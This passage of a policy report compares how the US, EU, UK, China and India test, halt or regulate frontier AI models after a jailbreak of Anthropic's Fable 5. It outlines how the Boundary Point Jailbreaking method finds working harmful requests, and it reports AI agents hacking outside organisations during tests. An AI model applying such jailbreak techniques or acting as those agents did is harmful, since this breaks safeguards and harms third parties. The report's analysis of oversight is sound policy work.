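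The third cause was the law. Export controls deal mainly with who receives an item and where, so Lutnick could shut out foreigners but could not order Anthropic to block a technique. In principle, Commerce could have offered an export licence that required a stricter classifier, but it would have needed a standard for the classifier and had none.

Restricting access by nationality would have made more sense if officials mainly feared the suspected Chinese access to Mythos 5. Even then, the model had few customers, and officials could have asked Anthropic to suspend the doubtful ones.

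### The testing centre's capacity and independence

Figures for CAISI's annual budget range from $10 million, in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), to $15 million, from IFP, an innovation policy think tank. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, $10 million would pay for 33 specialists and leave almost nothing for computers. UK AISI, the British institute, has about eight times that budget and more than 100 technical staff.

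The centre has also lost two directors. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then. By August, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

These problems matter more for the next halt than for the last one. The vacancy probably began after June, and the government already knew something about Fable 5 when Amazon called because CAISI had tested the model before its launch. But a small team may not be able to test a new technique on several companies' models over a weekend. Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on evaluating AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave. Older tests checked results, such as whether an agent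 had booked the right flight, but finding a serious mistake can require checking every step the agent took.

Other agencies could make up for some of this, but they have problems too. The Brennan Center reported in June that CISA, which co-leads the voluntary review, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA had mostly escaped budget cuts, but the administration had purged its leadership the year before.

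The Commerce Secretary can ask for CAISI's view on a jailbreak and then ignore it, and more money would not change that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the centre's responsibilities are not written into law, so even a budget as large as the British institute's might not give it enough authority.

Critics of the centre's informal reporting to the White House worry that findings will be softened to suit the industry, but for halts the opposite risk matters, that findings will be overstated to put pressure on a developer. White House officials negotiate with developers, and if they also control the test results, a developer cannot tell whether a bad result is a technical finding or a bargaining position. A tester whom the White House knows well may find it easier to stop an unnecessary halt at short notice, but that benefit would depend on who held the job. Published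 results would help any tester.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. The end of CAISSI's public reports fits that pattern, although staff losses could also explain it.

### The case for a broad halt

The best argument for the June halt is that an attacker may need only hours to copy a jailbreak, and officials cannot measure how far it reaches in that time. New methods have also made jailbreaks easier to find. In February 2026, the British institute developed one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. According to CNAS, an attacker starts with a batch of harmful requests that the model always refuses, which gives no clue about how to improve them. Adding random distortions to the text lets some through, and the share that gets through serves as a score.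 The attacker then gradually reduces the distortion while adjusting the attack to keep the score up, until the undistorted requests work. A classifier that blocks only the reported technique is a weak defence against someone who can produce new ones this way.

Some of the harm would also be permanent. Anthropic could turn Fable back on after a mistaken halt, but a hospital cannot take back patient records that a criminal has published. Suppose, in the terms of the earlier example, that a model has a one in ten chance of doing 2,000 of harm a day and a nine in ten chance of doing 5. The expected harm is about 205 a day, so officials without a narrower tool should halt the model even though it is probably almost harmless.

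Officials also had reason to doubt Anthropic's account, since the company stood to lose most from a halt. According to CNAS, Anthropic had disclosed in documents published with Fable 5 that the British institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. This is probably compatible with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But an official who knew about the British result and then heard about Amazon's could reasonably have suspected that the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic had claimed.

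All of this justifies a short halt much better than a long one. If a day of testing can show which of the two cases is true, nine times out of ten officials should lift the halt the next day, at a cost of 100. By 15 June, Anthropic's engineers and the government's researchers were working together in Washington. Officials could perhaps have learned most of what they needed that week, though the NSA's conclusion that users could remove the safeguards gave them a reason to continue the halt. A long halt can also do lasting damage, because an attacker may use another model to find a flaw that defenders would have found with Fable. Lutnick could have reduced that risk by setting a date to review the controls.

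### A severity scale for jailbreaks

When the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which companies use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic published a detailed draft in early July.

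The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Testers add up scores for four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different attacks it helps with;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
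- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Testers can raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

The draft uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that researchers disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

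Amazon's finding would probably have received CJS-0 if testers had accepted Anthropic's evidence that weaker models found the same flaws. The phrase "fix this code" is easy to discover, but ease of discovery would not have counted once the capability gain was zero. An official could still argue that testers should score the most the technique can do, not just what Amazon found with it. The draft would have given the two sides a specific question to test, which they lacked on 12 June.

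Anthropic's own scale would probably have cleared it, which is convenient for the company. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accepted that the jailbreak was minor and called the American response "outsized", but described the company as trying to write the whole industry's rules. CNAS had suggested a different scale, scored by the government, four days before Anthropic's proposal. It also measures universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks and how widely it could spread. Its fourth measure, depth, is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long automated task.

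The Frontier Model Forum took over the project, or at least took up a very similar one. In November it released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores each jailbreak from zero to three on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but had no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write it. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as capable as one with no safeguards. A three for scope means the same technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack. The capability gain score also limits the effect of the others, so a jailbreak that is easy to find but gives an attacker nothing new cannot rate highly.

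The Forum is inviting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the framework before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it also plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. Five months after Anthropic's proposal, the industry has a common draft but not yet a working standard. There are no reports that Commerce or any other agency has adopted the framework or decided which rating would justify a halt.

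Both versions compare a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, so the developers with the weakest safeguards affect everybody's score. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reported in July that testers had broken the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Fable 5's held. If a criminal can get the same help that cheaply from a rival model, a jailbreak of Fable may score zero. That makes sense when officials are deciding whether to halt Fable, because the criminal could still get that help after a halt. But the score is a poor guide to the overall danger, because attackers could get more help every year while each new jailbreak still scored zero.

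## How does the European Union put negotiation inside a legal procedure?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives European officials several legal steps between first contacting a developer and restricting its model. In June 2026, American officials had no such step between a phone call and an export order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from a developer, test its model, ask for a fix and ask for the model's withdrawal from the European market. It has held these powers only since 2 August 2026, and by early December there were no reports that it had used any but the first.

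The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, carries out most of the procedure. The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a threshold now under review, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The number of training calculations is a crude guide to how well a model can hack, but developers can check whether they have exceeded this threshold, unlike the NSA's, which is classified.

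### Launching without approval

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk criteria, and must assess and reduce the risks. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the developer does not have to wait for the result unless the Commission orders it to.

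Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 on how to meet the AI Act's duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that has not signed must show another way that it complies with the Act. European Commission guidance lists what companies file with the AI Office, and the Code sets the deadlines.

| What a signatory sends | When |
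|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework: how the company measures risks and when it adds safeguards | Within five business days of adopting or updating it |
| Model Report: the risks of one model and why the company considers them acceptable | By the launch in the EU; up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

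The full Model Report can reach the AI Office on launch day or three weeks later. Under the voluntary American review, officials can test the model before the first partners get it. The Commission has more power over a model already on sale, but it may have less chance to influence the launch.

### From a question to a withdrawal

The AI Office begins with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a developer discuss how the company tests its models and limits their risks. The European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases the talks do not settle.

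A scientific panel of outside experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90*. American officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak from the chief executive of Amazon.

The first formal step is a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer.

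The AI Office can then test the model, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the documents do not show whether the company complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office ask for the weights, the servers that host the model, and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. The Office can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see what the testers try. The American testing centre, by contrast, gets only what developers agree to provide.

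If the European Commission finds a problem, it can request measures under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask a company to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation in the EU, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask the company to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request.

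Oddly, the AI Act gives officials who have not evaluated a model clearer authority to ask for its withdrawal than for a fix. They need an evaluation before they can ask for a stricter classifier, for example, but a request for withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still reject a withdrawal if a classifier would have been enough, because EU law expects officials to choose the least restrictive measure that works.

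The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it asks for information, access or measures, but the developer has no right to one. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the dialogue on measures, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

If Amazon had taken its Fable finding to the EU's AI Office after these powers began, the office could have called Anthropic in, and Anthropic could have offered to block nearly all security work for a few weeks while it trained a better classifier. The Commission could have made the offer and its end date binding and left the model online. A binding decision would have given both sides the same text, whereas in Washington, Anthropic and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seem to have understood the company's promises differently.

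It is less clear what happens to a company that breaks such a commitment. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings, but the Act does not list a broken commitment as grounds for a fine. Officials might have to show that the company had also broken one of its duties or ignored a requested measure.

These steps take time, so the implementing regulation also contains an emergency power. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It first needs a prima facie finding, based on initial evidence, that the company has broken the Act. One jailbreak might not be enough for that finding, since developers have to reduce risks but cannot remove them all.

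A developer could challenge the emergency power by arguing that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators had not granted. The Commission created it in a regulation on procedural details, and Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to ask a developer to withdraw a model.

### Fines, hearings and courts

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

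The Commission has to send a company its preliminary findings before fining it. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages, and can see the documents behind the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the evidence under confidentiality terms. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

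The Court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. For measures such as withdrawing a model, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to the safeguards in the EU's general law on product checks. Under those safeguards, officials must state their exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, they can act first and hear the company afterwards.

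Anthropic had few of these protections on 12 June. But a European procedure would not necessarily have brought Fable back sooner, because a legal challenge does not suspend the Commission's decision unless the judges order a suspension.

In April, CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, asked the Commission to strengthen the rights of defence in its draft regulation and to do more to keep models secure during evaluations. The second request is reasonable, because each additional person with access to a model's weights gives spies another way to steal them.

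### Access to Mythos

The Commission had no power to demand access to a model when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It sought access for months, and Anthropic agreed only in June, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That would help ENISA defend European networks, but the AI Office would need its own access to judge how dangerous the model was.

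Members of the European Parliament complained that the rules were inadequate for models like Mythos. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, answered that the EU's cybersecurity framework was "designed to be future-proof" and needed proper implementation. But she accepted that talks on a new cybersecurity law might reveal gaps (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

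Anthropic's agreement also depended on Washington. In the same month, Commerce imposed its export controls, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, objected that Europe was "not a security risk" (*EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, The Star, 2026). The Commission still relied on negotiated access to American models in July, when it published a plan for AI and cybersecurity that consisted mostly of recommendations (Bertuzzi, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026).

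### The first requests, August to December 2026

On 31 July, two days before the powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which the companies' models hacked outside organisations during tests (The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was also expanding the AI Office. Virkkunen said earlier in the year that 140 people worked there, 40 of them on safety.

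The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

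One set of requests concerned safety. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after public release. The other set concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen later said about 10 companies had received the safety requests and about 20 the copyright requests, including Chinese firms (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Earlier reports of more than 30 companies receiving the copyright questions may have counted both sets.

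The Commission did not send a safety request to every leading developer. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. A company that talks openly may therefore avoid a formal demand, which is how Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite thought regulators should treat cooperative firms. Outsiders cannot check whether the Commission chose fairly, because it has not published a list of recipients.

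The requests are binding, but officials seem to be treating them as an early warning. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple" request without risking a fine. The AI Act does not distinguish simple requests from other requests about general-purpose models, and under Article 101 the Commission could fine a company for ignoring the first one. Euractiv reports that, in practice, the Commission sends a second request before it considers a fine.

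In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The subjects she listed were the same as in August, so she was probably describing the August requests and not a new round.

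The two companies may have a defence, because the Act mainly regulates models placed on the EU market. Legal experts disagree about whether it also covers a model that escapes during testing, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act does not cover unreleased models, the Commission would have no formal power over some of the riskiest moments in a model's development.

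Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not market it (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*), though this is her opinion and not a rule in the Act. By early December there were no reports of a formal evaluation, a binding commitment, a requested withdrawal or a fine. Nobody can yet say how long the procedure takes in a serious dispute or whether the Court would support the Commission.

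### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

The nearest European precedent for the Fable halt came under the EU's privacy law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on people's data, had not properly told them about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing users' data, so it blocked the service there.

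The Garante met OpenAI's executives by video in early April and a week later published a list of conditions with deadlines. By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object, and ask users for their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a system to verify ages. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, while the Garante's investigation continued.

ChatGPT was offline in Italy for about four weeks, longer than Fable was offline worldwide, so publishing the conditions did not make the process quick. But unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI knew what it had to do and by when, and its competitors could read the same conditions. The Garante also had an easier job, because checking whether OpenAI had added a privacy notice or an age question is much simpler than checking whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak.

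### Too slow, or too weak?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, and the Commission sent its questions about six weeks later. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in little more than four months, so users may have moved to a newer model by the time officials have asked for documents, tested the old one and heard the company. Google DeepMind and Anthropic similarly argue for industry-led standards with government oversight because safety practices change quickly (Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Writing the standards themselves would also give the companies more control over them.

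The delay matters less for faults in a company's methods, because a finding that a developer monitors its models badly also applies to its next model. It matters more for a sudden danger such as a new jailbreak, when the Commission would have to rely on its untested emergency power or on a quick offer from the developer. Commerce acted much faster with Fable, but on thin evidence.

The objection that the procedure is too weak is harder to answer, because a fine or a forced withdrawal threatens a company only if it wants to sell in Europe. In 2024, Meta kept a new Llama model out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer could offer its strongest model only to American partners and argue that the Commission has no right to inspect it. Europeans would then be unable to use the model to repair their software, while criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack European hospitals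 and banks.

Most leading developers have signed the Code and sell their models in Europe, which is a large market, so a complete withdrawal would be expensive. Delaying their most capable models for a few months would cost much less. The Commission also cannot compensate for a decision made in Washington. If Commerce bars exports of a model again, a developer may be unable to give the AI Office access to it, even if the developer wants to cooperate. Virkkunen's long-term answer is to develop European models faster, so that Europe does not depend on American or Chinese ones.

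## How do the United Kingdom, China and India handle releases?

Of the three countries, only China makes companies complete a government procedure before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Britain relies on a well-funded testing institute, but developers can refuse to let it test their models. India told platforms in March 2024 to get permission before offering untested models, dropped the demand two weeks later, and has since relied mostly on its laws about online content.

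### Britain tests by agreement

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and tests models before and after launch. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer gives the institute's staff access to a model, and they measure its dangerous skills, attack its safeguards and report their findings to the developer, which then decides what to fix and when to launch. Ministers decline to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute is testing, so outsiders learn about a test only if the institute or the developer mentions it.

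The institute has an annual budget of roughly $80 million, based on the Associated Press figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, and more than 100 technical staff. The government promised another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase depends on how many years that money covers.

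The tests do lead to changes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before launch. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that OpenAI had retrained classifiers and changed its enforcement in response. After the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI updated that model's safeguards. But the institute could not confirm that the final version resisted the attack, because the copy it received had a configuration problem. A regulator could have required OpenAI to supply a working copy before the launch.

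### When a developer says no

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the institute first. The *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations had received it, and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American developers, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that he did not have the model. Anthropic explained that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

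TNW's article describes Mythos 5.1 as the first major model that a developer had kept from the UK's safety testing institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower and probably safer claim that it was the first Anthropic model the institute had missed. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that some developers had already refused access, despite an agreement at the previous year's AI summit, and asked the next government to name those developers (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

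Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 launch, Politico reported that the White House had asked to test new models before the institute did. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official claimed this was standing policy, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra unless American officials had finished testing Astra first.

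Lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, persuaded the White House to restore access, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed by LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Anthropic faced no penalty for withholding Mythos 5.1, and the institute had nothing to threaten it with. A developer that declines mainly loses a free and skilled outside test, and perhaps some goodwill in London.

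Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent testers using Inspect, its open-source testing software, which evaluators in several countries already use. That would give the institute influence that Washington could not take away, but it would not give ministers a way to find out whether an upcoming model is dangerous.

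### Does Britain have a power to halt?

In January 2026, an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if the institute judged that the model could seriously help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited the laws on chemical and biological incidents and the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector. None of these laws would stop a company from launching a chatbot, and the procurement power, like the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, only affects what the state and its contractors buy.

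Ministers do have powers over what chatbots produce. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can fine services that fail to deal with illegal content, and can ask a court to block them in serious cases. In May 2026, a minister told the Commons that the government had also taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. He was answering MPs who wanted the government to do more, including Anneliese Dodds, who pointed out that the institute's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). The institute mostly looks for dangerous capabilities, so it's not surprising that it missed this.

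In July 2025, the UK government promised AI legislation in a written answer about mandatory testing (Parallel Parliament). When an MP asked about the bill in June 2026, the minister replied that the institute had early access because developers respected it (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). By October, the government was planning smaller legislative changes and a new way to respond to AI security incidents (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

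In November, MPs asked for much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator would be able to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a launch, and suspend a service whose risks its owner cannot control.

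The committee would keep that regulator separate from the institute, which seems wise because a developer may be more willing to show a weakness to a tester that cannot punish it. A harder problem is that, as the committee notes, most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could not make Anthropic hand over a model sold only to Americans.

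On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI from "bad actors". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). By early December there were no reports of a government bill to regulate frontier models, so the institute still evaluated models only when companies invited it to.

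### China's filing before a public launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public inside China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials read the phrase broadly, and in practice it covers general-purpose chatbots.

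Although a filing is legally only a record, in practice it works much like a licence, because a company that has not completed it should not open the service to the public. Baidu showed Ernie Bot in March 2023 and let invited users try it, but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after officials had cleared a first group of services.

The company first does the assessment itself or hires a testing firm to do it. The Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 risks to test for in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values" (which include subversion of the state, violence and pornography), discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

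The 2024 document sets numerical pass marks:

- A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.
- It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer, which stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.
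- Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

These numbers allow 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That tolerance may suit offensive content, where one bad answer does limited harm, but it is much less suitable for weapons. The document calls on providers to watch for longer-term dangers such as malicious code and biological weapons, but it has no pass mark for them. A Chinese company could therefore meet all the published marks with a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

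The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews them and may test the model itself before the national body decides. For the older algorithm filing, officials have 30 working days once the paperwork is complete. The review of a generative model has no comparable published limit and can take months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that his firm had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The firm asked other companies what they had done, adjusted its model and passed on the second attempt. So Chinese companies also have to guess what officials want, though they start from a published list.

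The procedure has nevertheless become routine. By the end of 2024 the CAC had recorded 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. Applications that only call a model already on the list go through a simpler local registration.

The measures cover public services and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A company such as Moonshot AI therefore needs a filing for its Chinese chatbot, but the measures do not clearly require one before it publishes the underlying model's weights for anyone to download. A foreign government would choose the opposite, since an attacker abroad is more likely to use the weights than the chatbot.

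### Regulatory talks

Chinese officials also bargain through regulatory talks, or *yuetan*, in which they summon a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and require them to fix it. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law let officials do this when they find a significant risk, without first proving a violation or imposing a penalty.

In 2015, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) set out a procedure for talks with online news services. Officials must tell the company the reason in advance, at least two must attend, and they must keep a record. They may publish the outcome. If the company does not correct the problem, they can warn, fine or suspend it, or revoke its licence. Anthropic received less formal treatment on 12 June, when officials set its deadline by phone. But the 2015 rules were not written for AI services, and Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether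 a company can challenge a talk in court.

In June 2025, the Shanghai office of the CAC summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with invented characters, after the media reported that the characters produced sexual content that could harm children. Officials told the company to fix the problem immediately, and it promised to do so. The measure applied to only one app, but other developers of AI companions could read about it.

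In December 2025 the CAC followed with draft general rules for AI services that imitate human personality. The draft required a security assessment when a company launched such a feature, and again when it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Shortly before the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable the custom humanlike agents on their services, the *South China Morning Post* reported.

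Both companies removed a popular feature without any reported fine. A published rule with a known date explains this well enough, so it need not be another result of informal pressure. The companies also had months to work out which feature was at risk, so they could remove it without withdrawing the underlying model.

Officials also use talks for other purposes. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which the company denied building. China and the United States were in a trade dispute over the same chips, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the CAC was acting on security concerns or seeking leverage.

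### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. It told them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested, and to label such models as fallible. Platforms had 15 days to report how they had complied. A week earlier, ministers had objected to an answer that Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

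Startups and investors protested, since nearly every new model is unreliable in some way. The junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said within days that the requirement applied to large platforms and not to startups, though the text made no such exception. He also described permission as a kind of insurance against lawsuits from users. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that still required labels but no longer required permission.

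The ministry had not published a test, a deadline for its own decision or a clear legal basis for requiring permission. A company that wanted to comply would not have known what to submit. The quick reversal suggests that a permission rule without a procedure is hard to defend, even for a government willing to make demands of large platforms.

India has since avoided requiring approval before release. In January 2025 it announced an AI safety institute, organised as a network of research bodies. Its November 2025 governance guidelines concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for now, and relied on existing laws and voluntary commitments. In February 2026 the ministry tightened its binding rules on platforms, which must label AI-generated material and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36 hours.

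Indian officials can still put heavy pressure on a company after launch. In January 2026, when users were making sexualised images of women with Grok, India's IT ministry gave X, the platform that hosts it, 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images. The ministry warned that X could lose its protection from liability for users' posts. Indian officials later said that X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. The government can also block a service under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, on grounds such as national security and public order. It used that power against TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020.

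### The three compared

| | United Kingdom | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is approval required? | No | In practice yes, for most public chatbots; not clearly for published weights | No; a permission rule lasted two weeks in 2024 |
| Are the criteria public? | The institute publishes some methods and results, but there is no threshold for release | Largely, with pass marks; officials' own tests are not public | Content and labelling rules are; there is no test of dangerous skills |
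| Who can halt a model? | Nobody, if the concern is a dangerous skill; a court can block a service over illegal content | The CAC and its provincial offices | The central government, by blocking the service |
| What does a refusal cost? | An outside test and some goodwill | The right to serve the Chinese public; possible suspension | Possible loss of legal protection, or blocking |

Much of the difference comes from where the developers are based. Baidu and ByteDance depend on Chinese users, so the CAC can expect them to wait for a filing. Britain and India mostly deal with American companies that can delay a launch there or not launch there at all, so a strict rule may harm their own citizens more than the developer.

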